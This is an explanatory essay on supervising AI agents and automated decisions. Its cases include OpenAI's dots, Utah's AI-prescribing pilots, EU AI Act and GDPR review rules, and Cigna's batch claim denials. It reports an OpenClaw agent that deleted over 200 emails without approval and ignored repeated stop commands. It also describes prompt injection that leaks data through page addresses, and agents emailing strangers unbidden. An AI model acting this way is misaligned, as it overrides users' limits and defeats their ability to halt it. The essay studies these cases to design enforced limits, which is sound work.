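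ChatGPT agent, however, refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, than the last version of Operator did (89 percent compared with 98 percent). So an agent can become very reliable at asking about purchases while becoming less reliable at declining transfers. The charity would want figures for both behaviors before connecting an agent to its bank.

### Dots and Muse

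ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to other products. On 29 September 2026, the company launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide.

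Watch mode makes little sense for an agent meant to work while its owner sleeps. When one of OpenAI's dots has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help by using read-only tools in the connected apps. For anything further, users choose what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

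In OpenAI's own examples, dots prepare work on their own but wait for the user's approval before contacting outsiders. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Both are level 5 on the ten-level scale. However, companies pick examples to reassure people, and what a particular dot does depends on the permissions its owner has given it.

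Approving a dot's idea is also harder than approving something the user asked for. People who told Operator to order shoes could compare the confirmation with their request. The man with the unsent invoice had made no request, so he had to check whether the publication owed him money, whether he had already billed it and whether the amount was right.

With Operator, a person had to be present whenever a website needed card details. By mid-November 2026, ChatGPT Wallet let dots pay at checkout with a saved card, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Wallet Lets Dots Pay at Checkout* (2026). This is more convenient, but it removes a pause that kept the user involved in some purchases, and an approval request or a spending limit now has to replace it.

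Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. Reynar notes that Meta, Google and OpenAI have all argued that an agent is only as useful as what it knows about a company. They are probably right, but this gives customers a reason to connect every account, and each connection may let the agent take more actions as well as read more. An office could get most of the benefit by giving the agent broad read access and limited write access.

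Even an agent that only reads web pages can leak private data. A malicious page can contain instructions telling the agent to put private data into the address of the next page it opens, which delivers the data to whoever runs that page. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on attacks designed to make it fetch and pass on sensitive information, and the agent resisted 67 percent of them in its visual browser. The test excluded OpenAI's other defences, so the complete product should have done better. OpenAI also restricted the agent's command line to downloading images and certain datasets, and this limit holds even if an attacker manipulates the model.

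### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

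In Yue's real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without asking. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated this in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. One carried the comment "Nuclear option" and was meant to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was working on.

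Yue said that her inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which includes the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and every email it has opened. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. The user's first instruction is in that older part, and a summary such as "the user wants old emails cleared out" would keep the task but lose the condition.

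An example with invented numbers illustrates why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox. Suppose the window holds 200,000 words and an average email has 300. A test inbox of 100 emails takes up 30,000 words, so the software never has to summarise anything. An inbox of 5,000 emails takes up 1.5 million words, so the software has to summarise about seven times. Later summaries can't restore an instruction that an earlier one dropped, so if each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that it survives all seven is only about 70 percent.

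OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule. Yue's account, in which the agent lost the rule, is more useful because it suggests storing the rule somewhere safe rather than training the agent better. But her account doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were only minutes old. The agent may have been working through a series of commands and not taken in new messages until it had finished.

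Either way, a chat message was a poor way to stop the agent in an emergency. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* explains that a single program, the Gateway, controls the whole session. Yue could send the Gateway text from her phone for the model to read, but she needed a control that shut the Gateway down.

The damage may not have been permanent, since email services often keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks.

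### Requests and enforced limits

Yue's instruction was a request to the model, so it worked only as long as the model had it, understood it and followed it. A limit enforced by the software around the model, or by the account the model uses, holds whatever the model does. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, the agent could not have deleted any email even after the instruction was lost.

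OpenAI's tests of Operator give a rough idea of how much written instructions can affect an agent's behavior. The company collected 31 situations in which a website tried to take over the agent, each of which had fooled an earlier version. The model was vulnerable in 62 percent of them without safeguards, 47 percent with warnings in its prompt, and 23 percent with the full set of changes to the model. The tests involved attacks rather than memory lapses, but they also show that written instructions can help without being dependable.

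After the incident, the agent added the rule to MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, according to 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. This is an improvement because the rule no longer depends on a summary, but nothing enforces it, and the agent can edit the file. Other people suggested a larger context window, which would only delay the problem, or a second OpenClaw agent to monitor the first. A monitor could help if it could block commands, but not if it could only send messages to the first agent.

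The food bank could replace most of its written requests with limits.

| Written request | Enforced limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask before you send anything" | The agent's account can save drafts but not send them | The officer sends a bad draft |
| "Don't delete emails" | The account has read-only access to the inbox | The agent misreads an email |
| "Don't spend more than £50" | The agent uses a prepaid card with £50 on it | The agent buys the wrong thing for £49 |
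| "Give me an hour to check" | The mail system holds outgoing messages for an hour | Nobody looks during the hour |

Draft-only access is the best default for an assistant that writes to strangers. It would have stopped the AI Village agents from emailing charities and journalists unless a member of staff pressed "send". Some email services grant drafting and sending as a single permission, so whoever sets up the assistant may need to put a small program between the agent and the mailbox that passes on drafts and rejects everything else. This works only if the agent doesn't have the mailbox password, which would let it bypass the program.

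A held outbox sends each message after a delay unless the user cancels it, so it suits messages that would do little harm if nobody checked them. A reminder to volunteers about Saturday's shift could go out this way, but an appeal to 4,000 subscribers should wait for approval.

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes a limit above which an agent needs a person's permission, such as a $20,000 threshold that pauses a $25,000 purchase of television advertising. A threshold on each purchase does not limit total spending. The same agent could buy two $12,500 packages without asking anyone, perhaps only because the seller offered them separately. The charity should therefore combine a threshold for single purchases with a monthly cap, and have the bank or card issuer enforce the cap. A cap that the agent calculates from its own notes can be lost, as Yue's instruction was.

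A card limit also doesn't cover everything an agent can commit its owner to. If the agent accepts a year's contract at £20 a month, a card with a £50 limit will pay the first bill, and the charity may still owe the rest. Signing contracts belongs on a separate list of actions that the agent can't complete.

These limits make the assistant less useful. An assistant restricted to drafts could have prepared the forgotten invoice, but its owner would have had to open the draft and press "send", even after agreeing to send it. That takes a few seconds for one invoice, but it would be tiresome for 200 routine replies a week, and the owner would be tempted to grant full access. A better compromise is to let the agent send freely to a short list of colleagues and have the mail system hold everything else as a draft.

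### Approving a list instead of each step

Yue sensibly asked for a list of suggestions she could approve together, so that she wouldn't have to answer a question about every email. Claude Code's users also seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, since they reject plans far more often. But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent carries out that plan and nothing else.

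Software can guarantee that no email is deleted from an inbox without the officer's approval. The agent gets read-only access and lists the messages it would delete. Once the officer has reviewed and approved the list, a separate program with permission to delete removes only those messages. If the agent loses its instructions halfway through, it may produce a bad list, but it can't delete anything itself.

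The officer can't read all 2,000 emails on a list, but can check a random sample of 60. If the charity still needs 100 of the 2,000, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it needs only 10, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a faulty rule, such as one that treats every message with an attachment as junk, but a poor way to find a single email from a solicitor. So the program should archive the messages and wait a few months before deleting them.

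## Utah's prescribing pilot, where supervision loosens in stages

The food bank could restrict a new assistant to drafts and let it send more on its own as it proved reliable. Utah is trying this approach with medicine. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. At first, doctors approve every prescription, but later they check only a sample of those the AI has already issued.

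Adults in Utah pay $4.99 a month for the company's app, Nolla Derm. They prove their identity, answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

### What the AI may prescribe

The AI can choose only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral acne drugs, including hormones and isotretinoin (Accutane), according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Automatic rules called hard stops block patients or pass them to a doctor if they are under 18, have severe acne, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

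The short list probably protects patients more than the reviews do, because it limits the harm a mistake can do. A badly chosen cream might irritate the skin or fail to clear the acne, but the patient can stop using it. The office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### The waiver and who is liable

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company Nolla a 12-month waiver that covers only the activities in its approved proposal. The waiver is not a state endorsement, and Nolla may not advertise it as one.

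The waiver protects Nolla from state penalties for breaking the waived rules, but patients can still sue for malpractice. Nolla's terms of service cannot disclaim liability for medical harm, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI or self-insure.

Every prescription also goes out under a human doctor's licence. In the pilot's later stages, however, doctors' names go on prescriptions they have not yet seen and may never see. The doctors still have a reason to set careful rules for the AI, but their signatures no longer mean that anyone has looked at the patient's case.

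### The three stages

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes out | 5 |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 7 |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation and side effect | 8 for most prescriptions |

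These details come from the state and from a Nolla blog post that ABC News quotes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. The state and the company are more likely to be right about their own rules. If they are, a mistake in stage 3 could go unnoticed for a month even if its case is sampled.

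To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. So supervision loosens only if the evidence supports it, much as a Wikipedia bot has to pass a trial before it can edit freely.

The pilot skips level 6, the veto window. This seems a missed opportunity, since acne is rarely urgent. If stage 2 held each prescription for a day while a doctor reviewed that day's cases, the doctor could stop a mistake before the patient used the medication. This would make the reviews earlier without adding to their number.

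The company would want to leave stage 1 because of the cost of reviews. If each review takes five minutes and a doctor costs $120 an hour, two reviews would cost $20, or four months of one patient's subscription. Reviewing one prescription in ten, once, would cost an average of $1 per prescription.

### How demanding the 95 percent rule is

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is 96 percent, there is about a 79 percent chance of clinicians agreeing with it on at least 95 of 100 cases. An AI with a true rate of 92 percent would reach that threshold about 18 percent of the time.

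The agreement rate also gives every disagreement equal weight. Five disagreements in 100 might all be about which of two mild creams to try first, or one of them might involve a patient who should have received neither. The separate rules on adverse events and hard stops are therefore more useful for safety. The agreement rate would be a better test if doctors wrote their own plans before seeing the AI's, because this would limit automation bias.

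### The earlier pilots for renewals

Utah had already let AI renew prescriptions that a doctor wrote. Its first such agreement was with Doctronic, whose system can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Doctors approve each renewal at first and later check a random sample of about 10 percent, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

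Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The state has since changed this to 250 within each group of medications, which was a substantial improvement. The original total averaged 1.3 prescriptions for each of the 192 drugs, so the AI could have left the first phase by prescribing blood pressure pills and then prescribed antidepressants with less supervision.

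The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated disagreements between its AI and the doctors as minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

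The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be overcautious. The rate of agreement between doctors is a useful benchmark, because nobody should expect an AI to agree with two doctors more often than they agree with each other. But measuring agreement can't detect mistakes that the AI and the doctors both make.

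A third company, Legion Health, has a stricter schedule for renewing psychiatric drugs. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, doctors must approve the first 250 renewals before they are issued and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI has to match the doctors' decisions more than 98 percent of the time in the first stage and 99 percent in the second. Nolla's AI has a harder task, because it assesses new patients, but it has to meet a lower agreement rate over fewer cases. The milder drugs Nolla's AI prescribes justify some of this difference. Doctors probably also disagree more about which acne cream to start with than about whether to continue a drug that works.

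### What 100 cases without a serious error can show

Suppose the doctors find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 cases. The AI may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If it makes a serious error in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that would give a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

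(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean cases, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and after 500 it could be about 0.6 percent.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. The last column of the table assumes they notice only 70 percent, about the share of rare targets that volunteers find in baggage scans.

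| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers notice all | If they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, stage 1) | 3% | 4.3% |
| 250 (Doctronic, one group of drugs) | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 500 (Nolla, stages 1 and 2) | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,250 (Legion, before sampling) | 0.24% | 0.34% |

If 10,000 people used Nolla's app after stage 2, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 serious errors. That may be tolerable for a mild cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

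Having two doctors in stage 1 helps catch errors. If each independently noticed 70 percent of errors, together they would notice 91 percent. In practice the combined rate would be lower, because some cases are hard for everyone and both doctors rely on the same photographs and answers. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, neither doctor can find it in the file. Stage 2 has only one reviewer, but by then some patients have used the treatment for a few weeks and can report side effects in the app's weekly check-ins.

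The rule also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. If only 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, the error rate for that group could be as high as about 6 percent even if the record shows no errors. The program may also expand to new kinds of patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said that he hopes the program will eventually accept patients from the age of 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. Data on adults with acne would be weak evidence for either expansion.

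Fadul also said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If doctors checked all of them and found no serious error, the limit would fall to about 0.03 percent. But if the 96 percent agreement rate applies to these cases, there were up to 400 disagreements, and the rate doesn't measure how serious they were. Publishing an analysis of those disagreements would reassure critics more than the number of cases tested does.

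Staged loosening is therefore a poor fit for the food bank's newsletter. After a year of 12 faultless issues, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 22 percent. The method suits replies to subscribers much better, because the agent may write 500 of them in a few months and each reaches only one person.

### Checking a sample afterwards

In stage 3, doctors see every case with a side effect or an escalation, so the random sample is mainly useful for catching mistakes that nobody reports. Like the AP's spot checks, a 10 percent sample will probably miss any given mistake. The AI would have to make 22 such mistakes before the sample had a 90 percent chance of including at least one.

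Sampling is better at revealing a general decline. Suppose the AI issues 300 prescriptions a month, and doctors check 30 and normally disagree with 4 percent of those. The state could require a return to full review after any month in which doctors disagreed with four or more of the 30. That rule would cause a false alarm in about 3 percent of months. If disagreement rose to 15 percent, the rule would detect the change within one month about 68 percent of the time, and within two months about 90 percent of the time.

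### Objections and replies

Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The state calls the board's concerns about supervision a useful part of the process. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, and the state consulted board members about Nolla before the launch. Later proposals will also go to outside evaluators. These changes suggest the board's pressure worked, although the board did not get a veto.

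Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that through the renewal pilot the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The state replies that it licenses no AI to practise medicine and that a doctor remains responsible. This is a good answer about liability, but it doesn't address Bressman's demand for evidence. An analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by TechRepublic, likewise found the Doctronic safeguards meaningful but the evidence before launch limited, and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results.

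Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority. In July, the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A regulator's decision not to intervene protects patients less than approval would, because the agency has not had to examine the system.

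The companies and the state mainly argue that the pilot will improve access to care. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Fadul says dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma. The argument is serious because some people who can't get an appointment go untreated. It also gives the state a reason to measure how many of Nolla's patients would otherwise have seen a doctor, since the AI does the most good for patients who would have gone without one.

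### Returning to stricter review

A company that has earned lighter supervision should return to closer supervision if the evidence changes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's rules for pilots like Nolla's require the company to report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI must then stop prescribing alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Nolla's agreement also requires it to follow an approved safety protocol, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

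The trigger is good, but it depends mostly on something going badly wrong. The office's list does not include a fall in agreement, which would often give an earlier warning. A missed hard stop should count too, even if the patient came to no harm, because it means a supposedly fixed limit failed.

The AI should also return to stage 1 when it is replaced with a new version, since doctors would have tested only the old one. It should do the same when it takes on a new drug or group of patients. Nolla's agreement already requires everyone who signed it to approve changes to the proposal in writing, so the state could require another 100 approved cases before it signs.

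## Laws that require human review, and reviews that take seconds

Utah sets its review rules for one company at a time, while the European Union's AI Act generally requires human oversight of whole categories of AI system. Two other European rules contain exemptions for human review. One exempts reviewed text from a labelling requirement, and the other restricts only decisions that a machine makes alone. A company that wants only the exemption has a reason to review only as much as the law requires.

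### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets out the duty, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help choose whom to hire. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, the system must let the people assigned to oversee it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies these to an agent that ranks job applicants.

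| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it misreads CVs set out in two columns |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank may be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a mark or a percentile |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Interview someone it ranked last |
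| Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely | Stop it before it emails the rejections |

The last requirement would have helped Summer Yue, who could only send chat messages to the agent while it deleted her email. Being able to reverse an output helps little once an applicant has read the rejection email.

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual for a law in naming a psychological effect, automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Awareness is probably not enough, since neither training nor instructions prevented the bias in experiments. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law puts too little emphasis on the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and question whether it should regulate the bias directly. They suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to current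 research on how people work with AI.

Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time they must spend on each case. A recruiter could have all five abilities and still accept every ranking without reading it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where other laws may treat a second check as disproportionate.

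### The timetable, and the agents outside Article 14

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which became law on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

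Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Companies therefore still have little official guidance on what effective oversight means in practice.

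Most of the agents in the earlier cases would probably fall outside Article 14 even after 2027. Writing a newsletter, reverting vandalism, reporting an earthquake and editing code are not in themselves high-risk uses. An AI that prescribes acne cream might well count as a medical device, and the product rules could then bring it under Article 14.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Under the draft, customers can also take on a maker's duties by changing what a system is for. If the food bank's officer used the newsletter agent to rank job applicants,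 the charity could take on those duties.

Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A recruitment tool can therefore be high-risk even if a person makes every final choice. This seems the right approach, because a company can't escape the category by hiring someone to click "approve". Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) describes exemptions for minor roles, such as organising the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The draft also treats connected agents as one system if their outputs feed into the same decision, so a company can't split a hiring decision into small, exempt steps.

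### Reviewed text needs no label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. An organisation is exempt if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

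Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) adopted in July, a reviewer with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, review by another AI system, and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" don't count. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption lapses. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

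The food bank's newsletter could fall under this rule if it had readers in the EU. Anyone can subscribe, so it probably counts as published. An article about a cut to welfare benefits is clearly on a matter of public interest, though a notice about the Christmas raffle probably isn't. To qualify for the exemption, the officer has to do more than read the benefits article for tone before sending it. Checking its figures against the government's announcement would probably be enough.

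The AP's earnings stories, which no one reads before publication, also concern public matters, but the Act covers only AI systems, so stories from fixed templates may well need no label. Bloomberg's AI summaries would need either a label or a real check before publication. Being able to remove a bad summary later would not be enough.

Nominal review is tempting because real review takes much longer and outsiders can't tell the two apart. If a website publishes 50 AI-written articles a week, checking the facts at 20 minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, while approving them at ten seconds each would take about eight minutes. Either way, the articles appear without an AI label and with an editor's name on the site.

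Regulators could ask for records of human review, but the rules on these have remained modest. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps publishers show they comply. Its first draft would have had them log the reviewer and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Signatories to the final version commit to "appropriate policies" for review, in proportion to their size, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. News organisations may rely on their existing procedures. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how national authorities judge compliance.

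A reviewer's name and a date would do little to prove careful review, since an editor who approves 50 articles in eight minutes can sign all of them. Records of what the reviewer checked and corrected, and of whether they caught errors planted as a test, would be better evidence.

The exemption is still defensible. A label warns readers to be careful but doesn't correct errors, so a publisher that really checks its facts helps readers more. And if every article made with any AI involvement carried a label, readers would soon learn to ignore the labels. The weakness is in enforcement, because an honest publisher that pays for 17 hours of checking has to compete with one that pays for eight minutes.

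### Agents that write to people

A different part of Article 50 covers agents that email, book or negotiate. Their makers must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's guidelines add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for. A company can avoid disclosure only if a person properly reviewed and sent the messages, not just because someone could have reviewed them.

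This rule addresses the problems that AI Village and MJ Rathbun caused more directly than Article 14 does. If MJ Rathbun had disclosed whom it acted for, Scott Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to immediately. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the rule. But the duty falls on the system's maker, and an operator who can edit an agent's instructions can probably remove the disclosure.

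### Decisions based solely on automation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has dealt with nominal review since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually qualify, while sending them a newsletter would not. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

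Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators require human oversight to be more than a token gesture, so a company can't escape the rule just by having an employee click to approve each decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it.

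In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further. It held that calculating a person's likelihood of repaying a loan is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the resulting score. The case involved a woman who had been turned down by a lender and asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores.

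The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could question only the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain it. The ruling therefore makes it harder for two companies to avoid responsibility by having one produce a result and the other supply the person who accepts it.

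However, as with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate is weak evidence that nobody is really reviewing. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A careful clerk who catches 40 of the errors and makes no others will follow the machine 96 percent of the time, while a clerk who reads nothing will follow it 100 percent of the time. The regulators' questions about authority, competence and evidence are more useful, though a company can answer all of them well on paper. Measuring the share of errors each clerk catches would distinguish the two clearly, because the careful clerk catches 80 percent and the other catches none.

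The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported in July 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

### Cigna's doctors

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The health insurer Cigna shows how little the doctor's sign-off can involve. In March 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described Cigna's procedure in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

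A program called PxDx flagged a claim if the test or treatment was not on Cigna's list of accepted matches for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

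At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on the claims. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The time saved came from skipping the review that the law seemed to require.

One of the patients, a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually decided that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, according to documents the reporters obtained. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong and those patients appealed at that rate, they would have challenged only 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials.

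Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that used no AI and helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. That last point is true, but a patient who expected the insurer to pay still gets the bill.

A better defence than Cigna's is that doctors may do more good by carefully checking a program's simple rule once than by reading every claim it affects. AP editors could likewise correct a faulty template for all later stories. But this works only if the rule uses all the relevant facts. A diagnosis code leaves out most of a patient's history, which is the reason for having a doctor look. An insurer that believes in its rule should tell patients that a rule rejected their claim, rather than put a doctor's name on the decision.

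Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argued that their insurance plans promised a medical director's judgment and that an algorithm had made the decision instead. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

California also passed a law, in force since January 2025, that bars AI from deciding on its own that care is medically unnecessary. Requiring only a licensed professional's decision would have done little about Cigna, which already had doctors' signatures. The law's requirement that the professional consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances is more useful, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds.

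### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks these laws have a more basic problem than weak enforcement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required meaningful human input. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They rarely judge an algorithm's advice correctly, deferring to bad advice and rejecting good advice.

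The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes things worse, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

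Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

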